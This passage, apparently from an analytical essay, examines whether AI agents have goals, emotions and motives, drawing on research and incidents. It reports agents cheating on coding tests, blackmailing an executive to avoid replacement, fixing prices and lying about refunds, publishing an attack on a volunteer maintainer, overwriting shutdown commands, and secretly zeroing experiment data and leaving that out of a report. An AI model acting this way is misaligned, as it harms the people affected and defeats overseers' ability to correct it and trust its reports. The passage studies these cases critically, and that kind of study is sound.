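A mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two paths. After ten choices, the odds that the mouse is responding to the cheese rather than choosing at random would typically be about 7 to 1 for the first mouse and 1,024 to 1 for the second. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its choices equally well.

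The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, and it falls as a goal gets easier. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, reaching it became weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. They also prove that if all of an agent's influence on a later outcome passes through an earlier one, the agent will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent that gathers credentials only to pass a test can therefore look just like one that wants credentials for their own sake.

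They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we choose to measure. If we scored a language model against its own words, it could appear highly goal-directed whatever it wrote. If we fail to measure what an agent is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires running other strategies in the same environment, so the transcripts alone aren't enough to calculate it for the break-in.

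Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from a harmful event, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and ask whether the car acted as if it were aiming for it. Their intention quotient compares the car's actual strategy with the strategies that would have made the collision most and least likely:

quotient = (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

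Suppose the most dangerous strategy would have caused a collision with probability 0.9, the most careful with 0.1, and the car's actual strategy with 0.3. The quotient is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, whereas we would expect 1 from a car trying to hit someone. The denominator, called the "scope of agency", measures how much difference the car could have made. On sheet ice it might be only 0.02, and then the quotient means very little. When the evidence is thin, the method generates similar scenarios, for example with the car going slower or the pedestrian visible earlier, and checks what the car would have done in them.

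A high quotient doesn't prove an intention in the ordinary sense. The man who keeps pumping poisoned water to earn his wages could score 1 for poisoning the household, since he does exactly what a poisoner would do. Scenarios that separate the wages from the poisoning would distinguish him from a poisoner. If we paid him the same to leave the pump alone, he would probably stop, while a poisoner would keep pumping.

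### Whether the measures find goals or only fit them

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that the same behavior can fit several goals, depending on how finely we describe them. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want the cheese now or only want to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win within a certain time or just to win.

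Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases where these measures fail. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If the maze contains two mice, each one's best move can depend on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They infer that the measures capture how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

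They don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment tested one method on very simple networks, and other researchers study a model's activity while it runs, but it does show that knowing every weight needn't tell us what a network is for.

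Most of the trouble with finely described goals arises because nobody has yet run the tests that would tell them apart. We can swap the cheese to find out whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese. An empty maze provides no evidence, just as a charger that is always on the left provides no evidence against the habit. The case of the two mice is a more serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to score 1,200 agents on a message board. But the difficulty is a limit on what we can calculate, and we manage to predict people in crowds without solving the equations.

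Dennett could accept that a measure shows only how well a model fits, because on his account good fit is what makes the pattern real. We choose which hypotheses to compare, but anyone who compares the goal with the left-turning habit using the same probabilities will get 59,049 to 1. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, he would say there is no fact about which one the agent has.

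Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations and record how persistent the agents are and how they respond to norms, without attributing goals to them. But researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence. An agent that tries a stolen password and then tries to exploit a software flaw has persisted only if both attempts served the same goal.

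### What a familiar story adds

These objections may rule out talk of civilizations even if they don't rule out talk of goals. Olson pointed out that one could describe a viral infection in heroic style. Part of the complaint was that a familiar plot adds properties that nobody observed.

Patel's account has many such details. He writes that agents became "giddy with excitement" on finding the message board, and that the one that started it was "delighted by this underground brotherhood". The transcripts contain an "OH MY GOD!" and talk of a collective, but Patel added the giddiness, the delight and the brotherhood. He also writes that volunteers left "diary entries" and that the newer model "wasn't gonna miss out on the fun". Each detail makes the story easier to follow but less likely to be entirely true. If a story adds five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right,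 the chance that all five are right is about 33%. People tend to think a more detailed story is more likely, a bias called the conjunction fallacy, which Grzankowski and colleagues mention.

A familiar story can also lead us to expect things that don't happen. Conspiracies in films have informers, and this one had none.

Patel replies that all abstractions are imperfect. We can also remove the delight from his account without changing what it says about what the agents were trying to do. The same applies to the aliens Shevlin imagines, who have an advanced civilisation but a biology so strange that they have nothing like our emotions, or even pain. We could hardly make sense of what they did without supposing that they believed and wanted things, but we would not need to suppose that they were ever giddy.

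Patel also points out that the agents themselves used the word "collective". This is weaker support for his view, because a model that has learned from human writing will use human words for itself whether or not they fit. Shevlin describes a Claude model that ran a small vending business in Anthropic's offices and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The model could not do this, so its self-description was a poor guide to its behavior.

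Some of the historical vocabulary does help predict what agents do. "Civilization" implies that knowledge outlives the people who discover it. A reader who took the word seriously in early July would have expected later agents to continue the work of earlier ones, and agents did find the old board and build on it. "Leader" suggests that someone will take over when a leader goes, and the agent that started the board did hand its notes to a successor. We can test each such word by deleting it and seeing whether our expectations change. On the evidence so far, deleting "giddy" doesn't change them.

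Other emotional words are harder to judge. One agent deciding whether to sacrifice its run wrote that it was doing an "emotional check". Its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, but fairness was a reason to make the sacrifice, and it did. These words came before the decision, so they may have helped to produce it. If models act out human characters, some of the human detail that seems decorative could predict what an agent does next.

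## The view that agents act out human characters, anger and greed included

One of OpenAI's agents, which learned to write from people, consulted its "gut" before it gave up its run. Some researchers conclude that an agent plays a character based on people and the stories they tell, and does whatever that character would do.

On this view, an agent acts out a character who cares about fairness, status, being useful and being wronged. If this view is right, "indifferent" describes agents poorly, since even a spiteful one has human concerns. The view also explains some behaviour that doesn't help an agent succeed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and that its decisions seem to get worse when it does. A person who was losing might well react this way, though panic would be no use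 to an agent that only wanted to win.

### Three accounts of what a model does when it replies

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave the best-known account of models as role-players in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A chatbot playing twenty questions may say it has thought of an object, but unlike a person, it has not picked one. If we give up and ask for the answer, then rewind the conversation and ask again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think a model treats characters the same way, keeping open a range that fits the text so far and narrowing it with each new line.

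On this account, a model that says something false may be playing someone who is mistaken or lying, and one that pleads not to be switched off is playing someone who wants to live. Shanahan and colleagues still see a danger, because an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who has one.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that a network learns in pre-training to simulate a huge cast of real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs, and that post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They say it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as we attribute them to people in a novel. As evidence, they cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same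 direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

*What are large language models doing?*, by the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), gives a less generous account. Frankish adopts Dennett's intentional stance and asks ChatGPT questions about where the novelist Balzac got married. We can predict the answers, including where his bride was that day and which town a fan should visit, only by supposing that the model believes he married in Berdychiv. Frankish therefore credits it with millions of beliefs, but he sees no reason to think it wants to inform or help anyone, because it has no needs that talking to us could meet. The only desire he grants it is to play what he calls the chat game, which means producing replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. He concludes that models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt",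 meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

Frankish argues that people don't get the same treatment because their words belong to a vast web of other behaviour, and we need many more desires to make sense of it. This is a fair distinction for a chatbot. But an agent that spends money, runs experiments and publishes articles has a web of other behaviour too, so by Frankish's own reasoning we may need to attribute more desires to it. He could reply that the agent is just playing a bigger game. We would then still need to know which character it is playing before we could predict any of its moves, and we would base most of those predictions on the character's desires.

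### Whether the motive belongs to the character, the network or neither

Marks and colleagues set out several views on whether the network has goals of its own, and don't choose between them. The network may be like an operating system, with the character as a program running on it. The network then has no more goals than the laws of physics do, and every motive belongs to the character. At the other extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, and wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, which may be quite alien, and could drop the mask when that suits them. Even a perfect understanding of the character would not be enough to predict what such a system would do.

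A third possibility is that a simple mechanism in the network switches between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character has lied, but the system as a whole still misleads the user. In the same way, a network trained to keep users chatting might learn to pick whichever character holds their attention, even if none of the characters wants to keep them chatting.

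The evidence fits neither extreme very well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A monster behind a mask would presumably have kept pursuing its goals. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. The message said the flip would decide between a task Claude likes, a probability problem, and one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. The model wrote the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave both outcomes about even odds.

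The preference appeared where the user was supposed to be speaking, so it had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Either the network has taken on the preference, or the character's traits leak into everything the network writes. The difference is small for most predictions about agents, because the preference is the same in both cases. It would matter a great deal if the network's preferences ever differed from the character's.

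### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to the agent's measurements, the change made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the task was meant for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he had reserved the task so that a beginner could learn from it, and that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

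The agent searched Shambaugh's past work, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy. It then posted a link under the rejected change with the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) labels all this "Counterattack" and lists lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

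If a person had published the article, we would say that he was angry. Shambaugh instead described the agent as trying to "bully its way into your software", which makes the article a means of getting the code accepted. The agent's plans fit both descriptions. It meant to watch whether Shambaugh backed down and to consider appealing to the other maintainers, which could help get the code accepted. It also wanted to keep a permanent record of "bad behavior" and build a case for "AI contributor rights", which wouldn't help with this change but is what someone with a grievance would do. It later published an apology.

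The agent's anonymous operator eventually published the file that described its character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a "soul" document in plain English. This one told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should not let humans or AIs bully it, should always support free speech, and should not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the document was, with none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have sent the agent little more than short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally.

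The operator may be lying, and the file may be incomplete. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Even if the agent acted alone, nobody knows who wrote the aggressive lines. OpenClaw encourages agents to edit their own soul documents, and the operator did not remember when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

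Gizmodo was sceptical about calling the episode cyberbullying and noted that the article was full of clichés such as "Let that sink in". One of Shambaugh's readers objected that the agent had no feelings to hurt and was only responding as it had seen others respond on the internet. People who hold the character view can accept all of this, because the internet contains countless posts by programmers who feel that a project has snubbed them, and the agent's article resembled those posts. The clichés didn't make the article harmless, since Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

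### Desperation, calm and anger inside Claude

We can't tell from Rathbun's words whether anything like anger was at work in the model behind them. That requires looking inside a model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each one. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the network's activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. For each emotion they worked out a characteristic pattern, called a vector because it is a direction in which those numbers can shift.

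A vector found this way might only track emotional words. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a user say how much Tylenol they had taken, and varied only the number. As the dose approached a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate 2026 paper, addresses the same concern by using input texts that contain no emotion words.

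Researchers can also strengthen or weaken an emotion artificially, which they call steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × vector

Steering with an emotion vector at a positive strength pushes the model towards that emotion, and a negative strength pushes it away. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it worked on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Without steering, the "desperate" vector's activation rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its cheat had passed the tests. Steering towards desperation made cheating more common and steering towards calm made it rarer, so the "desperate" vector helps cause the cheating.

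Anthropic found the same pattern in tests where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering it towards desperation raised this to 72% and steering it towards calm lowered it to zero, according to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*. A moderate dose of anger also increased blackmail. With a large dose, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with.

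The indifference view does not easily explain this last result. An agent that cares only about staying in service should use the secret in whatever way best keeps it there. The very angry model gave up its advantage and harmed the executive anyway, as people in a rage do. In terms of the earlier formula, it acted as if its weight on harm had become negative. The experiment shows how anger affects Claude, but because the researchers induced the anger, it does not show how often Claude gets angry on its own.

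When an agent shows anger, the cause may be concern for someone else. The "angry" vector became active when a user wanted help keeping young, low-income people engaged with a product because they spent a lot. An indifferent agent would have no reason to react to such a request.

The model's writing did not reliably reflect its internal state. With less calm, the model cheated and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." With more desperation, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. The excited messages in the Hugging Face break-in are therefore weak evidence of an emotional state, and a sober chain of thought is weak evidence against one.

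The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions and may return to Claude's own reactions at the end. A grudge that lasted for days would need something else to sustain it. Rathbun had its soul document and its blog, and an agent that reads its own angry posts each time it starts work has a reason to continue in the same tone.

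None of this settles whether Claude feels anything, since a functional emotion need not be felt. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether such states can teach us about emotion even in biological brains. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant's view of itself could matter anyway. If the Assistant resembles a person, it may regard itself as deserving consideration, and a network that portrays it as mistreated may also portray it as resentful. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, partly to avoid sabotage by a vengeful character. Training it to deny having emotions could backfire, because the network might learn to portray a character who hides them.

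### Greed in simulated businesses

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and handles refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs. The agent's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

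TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of what Claude did along the way, which includes fixing prices with competitors, exploiting a competitor in a desperate situation, and lying to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to pay.

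An order to maximise profit explains why the agent wanted money. A manager who squeezes suppliers for an employer isn't necessarily greedy, and neither is an agent that does so because someone told it to. The unpaid refund is slightly better evidence of the agent's motives. It was worth about 0.04% of the final balance, so even a slight concern for the customer should have been enough to make the agent pay, unless it gave customers no weight because it knew they were simulated.

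The order doesn't explain why other models with the same goal behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later Claude model still joined price cartels, but less often. It was never caught deceiving anyone, and it made less money. The misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5, which formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It planned to supply one competitor wholesale, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

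In a July 2026 vending test, Claude Opus 5 ended with a record average of $11,182 after inventing rival bids and ignoring complaints that called for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, during which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices. Five days before these results came out, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

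Differences in training must account for much of this variation, but they could do so in several ways. Opus 4.8 may have played a more honest trader, followed a rule against lying, or failed to notice some profitable tricks. The gap between Anthropic's test results and Andon Labs' fits the character view fairly well. A model may play a scrupulous assistant in one setting and a ruthless dealer in another, and in human writing the phrase "whatever it takes" usually comes before something ruthless. But an agent that gave no weight to other people's interests would also be honest when a test rewarded honesty and cheat when cheating was more profitable. One could test the two explanations by keeping the goal and changing only the tone of the instructions, for example by asking the agent to run the business well and end the year with as much money as it can, since an indifferent agent should cheat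 as before.

### Malice from training on bad code

Price-fixing is profitable, so it isn't evidence of malice. An effect called emergent misalignment is better evidence. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned people or politics, but the retrained model expressed a wish to harm or rule humans when asked about other things. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. Training on wrong medical advice has a similar effect.

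The persona selection model explains this by the sort of character who would have written the examples. Suppose that before the extra training, the network's odds that the Assistant is malicious are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of the code they write, while a decent one does so by accident in one case out of twenty. Each example with a hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05, or 10. After two examples the odds are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1. A malicious programmer is also more likely than a decent one to want to hurt people, so training on the bad code makes the Assistant more hostile too.

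If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would write it, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Experiments support this. When researchers add such a request to the training examples, a technique called inoculation prompting, the same bad code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The arithmetic is only a sketch, since training does more than update odds, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the idea too strong.

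Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside retrained versions of GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity they call the "toxic persona". The models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. The pattern also becomes active when the model processes ordinary text that quotes morally questionable characters. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training text instead. The more descriptions of AIs behaving badly they included, the worse the finished assistant behaved, while descriptions of AIs behaving well improved its behavior.

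Training on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make a language model talk like a villain, though talk is weaker evidence of intent than action. The model had the architecture Newport had in mind when he called it nonsensical to suppose that a language model could develop malicious intent. Marks and colleagues once wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training gave the model that goal, and the paperclip answer came from stories about AI.

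Yet the effect may reach beyond talk. According to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a set of notes on the paper, Claude models trained to cheat on coding tasks showed impulses towards sabotage and a desire for world domination. Reinforcement learning often rewards cheating by accident. OpenAI had rewarded its research model for probing forbidden parts of its environment, so by this reasoning its agents might have become hostile. But METR's table of the agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face does not include hostility. Perhaps the training examples looked more like zeal than ill will, or perhaps the effect is weaker in practice than in experiments designed to find it.

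### Whether an acted motive is weaker than a real one

Even if an agent is only playing a character, its commands run on real computers, and Rathbun's article named a real person. People who find role play reassuring seem to have in mind something like a stage actor. An actor who plays Hamlet doesn't kill the actor who plays Polonius, because the sword is a prop and he has motives of his own, such as staying out of prison. If the network is like an operating system, nobody behind the character has motives that could hold it back. A shoggoth might hold it back, but only for its own reasons.

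Acted motives change more easily than most human ones. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant character and make it behave less like an assistant. A few lines in a soul document can make a coding assistant act like a god who won't stand down. This instability makes an agent's good intentions less dependable than a person's, but its bad ones easier to remove. Someone with a settled grudge can stay predictable for years, but to predict what an agent will do, we also need to know what it has just read.

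Christiano expected an AI's preferences to be messy and thought that even a tiny amount of kindness might save us. A character modeled on human beings is likely to have some kindness, which makes the character view more hopeful than the indifference view. But a resentful AI may also harm people even when it gains nothing by it, a danger the indifference view leaves out.

### Whether reinforcement learning wears the character away

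This view depends on the character surviving further training. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-seeking without a human character. Networks that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models may be different. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and a network that can already simulate people who pursue goals has little need to learn goal-seeking from scratch. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers.

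The evidence on how much models learn in post-training is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pre-training text, but Donoway and colleagues trained small models to solve chess puzzles that they apparently could not solve before. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues did not notice the character becoming a worse guide to how models behave during 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but they expect that further increases could change this.

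Some behaviour already fits no character. No real or fictional person would habitually open a calculator to add 1 and 1, as GPT-5.1 does, and a reward for using the calculator explains the habit well enough. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case. Like people, they appealed to fairness and had scruples about deceiving a stranger, but none of them informed on the others and hardly any seemed to free-ride. A defender of the character view can answer that the characters include fictional AIs, and that the selfless member of a hive is a stock figure in science fiction. But with so many characters to choose from, almost any behaviour would fit one of them.

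The view is easier to test by checking which traits occur together. If it is right, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks should become less trustworthy elsewhere, unless its instructions made cheating acceptable. If later models learn to cheat without changing in any other way, we could no longer explain their behaviour by a single character and would have to look for each motive separately.

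## How experiments tell a motive from confusion

Suppose a company discovers that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. The agent may have wanted to escape oversight, or it may have been trying to speed up a slow program without realising what the code was for. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating misconduct by AI, uses this case to explain why the difference matters. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would try to get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

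### One action, many pairs of belief and desire

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. We usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate), so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and one action isn't enough to determine both. The deletion could be explained by a desire to escape combined with a true belief about the code, or equally well by a desire for speed combined with a false belief.

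A model's beliefs also change with what it has just read. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A model that calls itself Qwen may therefore be sincere, even if it called itself Gemini an hour earlier.

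At other times a model seems to know that it is writing fiction, in which case a false line isn't an attempt to deceive the person who asked for the story. One scenario in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

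The best evidence that a person is being deceitful is an action that contradicts what they say they believe. When a chatbot that only talks contradicts itself, we have to decide which of its statements to trust. Deceit is easier to judge in agents because we can also compare what they say with what they do.

Something can mislead others without intending to. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues also imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. We could find out more by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it just keeps whining, it is probably following a habit.

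A counterfactual test reruns a situation with one thing changed to see whether the behaviour changes too. Some AI systems need this kind of test. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the software checking for bias. The model may have planned this, or training may have given it a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could tell.

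### What went wrong when researchers taught apes to sign

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have been too quick to find motives. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It compares claims that models are "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with earlier claims that apes had learned language.

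In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language over several years. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people thought this showed she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees.

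Terrace then recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs, whereas earlier researchers had noted down whatever impressed them. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. He could have produced it by signing more or less at random until someone gave him the orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results.

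Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain of missing controls. In the study that introduced the term "sandbagging" for deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, as an obedient model would. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against Stockfish, which Summerfield and colleagues accept was cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the engine, when some may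 just have been bad moves.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to wording that implies a mind. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and researchers concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this conclusion to saying that a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs knows whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is fair to that experiment, but less fair to agents that bring up the possibility of a test themselves in the middle of a task.

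Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the danger of AI scheming seriously, and their criticism isn't meant to show that AI can't scheme. They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are becoming more capable every few months.

Later work has answered some of these complaints. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran their scenarios 20 times per model, gave margins of error and published the transcripts. Other researchers have rerun well-known experiments with single sentences removed. But the scenarios are still contrived, and Lynch and colleagues say they searched for ones that would produce interesting failures. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it put little weight on such demonstrations when it assessed agents inside AI companies. The wording has changed least, with Lynch and colleagues still defining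 one kind of failure as a model pursuing "its own motivation", although they now treat the reason for each action as something to investigate.

### Blackmail and shutdown

In the best-known of these experiments, from 2025, Lynch and others working with Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional companies. In the blackmail scenario, some models threatened to reveal an employee's affair, apparently to avoid a planned shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, which the experiment's supplementary material acknowledges.

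Two later studies, both described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, tested whether the models blackmailed people because they wanted to survive. Hopman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when they removed an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone.

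The instruction clearly accounted for much of the blackmail, but this doesn't rule out a motive. It may have drawn the model's attention to a threat against something the model already favoured, and the model still chose blackmail in 18% of runs without the instruction. The finding by Macar and colleagues is more direct evidence against self-preservation, and Anthropic's work on emotion concepts suggests desperation as another possible cause. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misconduct in the original blackmail tests.

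The dispute about shutdown came closer to being resolved. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Summerfield and colleagues suspected that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might be unsure in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

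Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the behaviour and found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Changing the instructions was useful because all three explanations in the table fit the original result but predict different things once the situation changes.

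| Explanation | If shutdown clearly takes priority | If shutdown comes after the last problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model wants above all to keep running | Resists | Resists |
| The model wants above all to finish the problems | Resists | Complies |
| The model is unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |

The result in the middle column counts against the first two explanations, but it doesn't rule out a weaker wish to keep running that clear orders override. Such a wish would be harmless while the model obeys clear orders, but it could matter if later training made the model less obedient.

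In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues found behaviour that is harder to explain as confusion. They placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI safety project where it had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post. In one run, Gemini replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It had reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team: "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It left the change out of its report and admitted it only when the leader asked direct questions.

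Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and in eight more it interfered but told the team. With so few runs, its true rate of secret interference could be from about 34% to 74%. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or altered the experiment.

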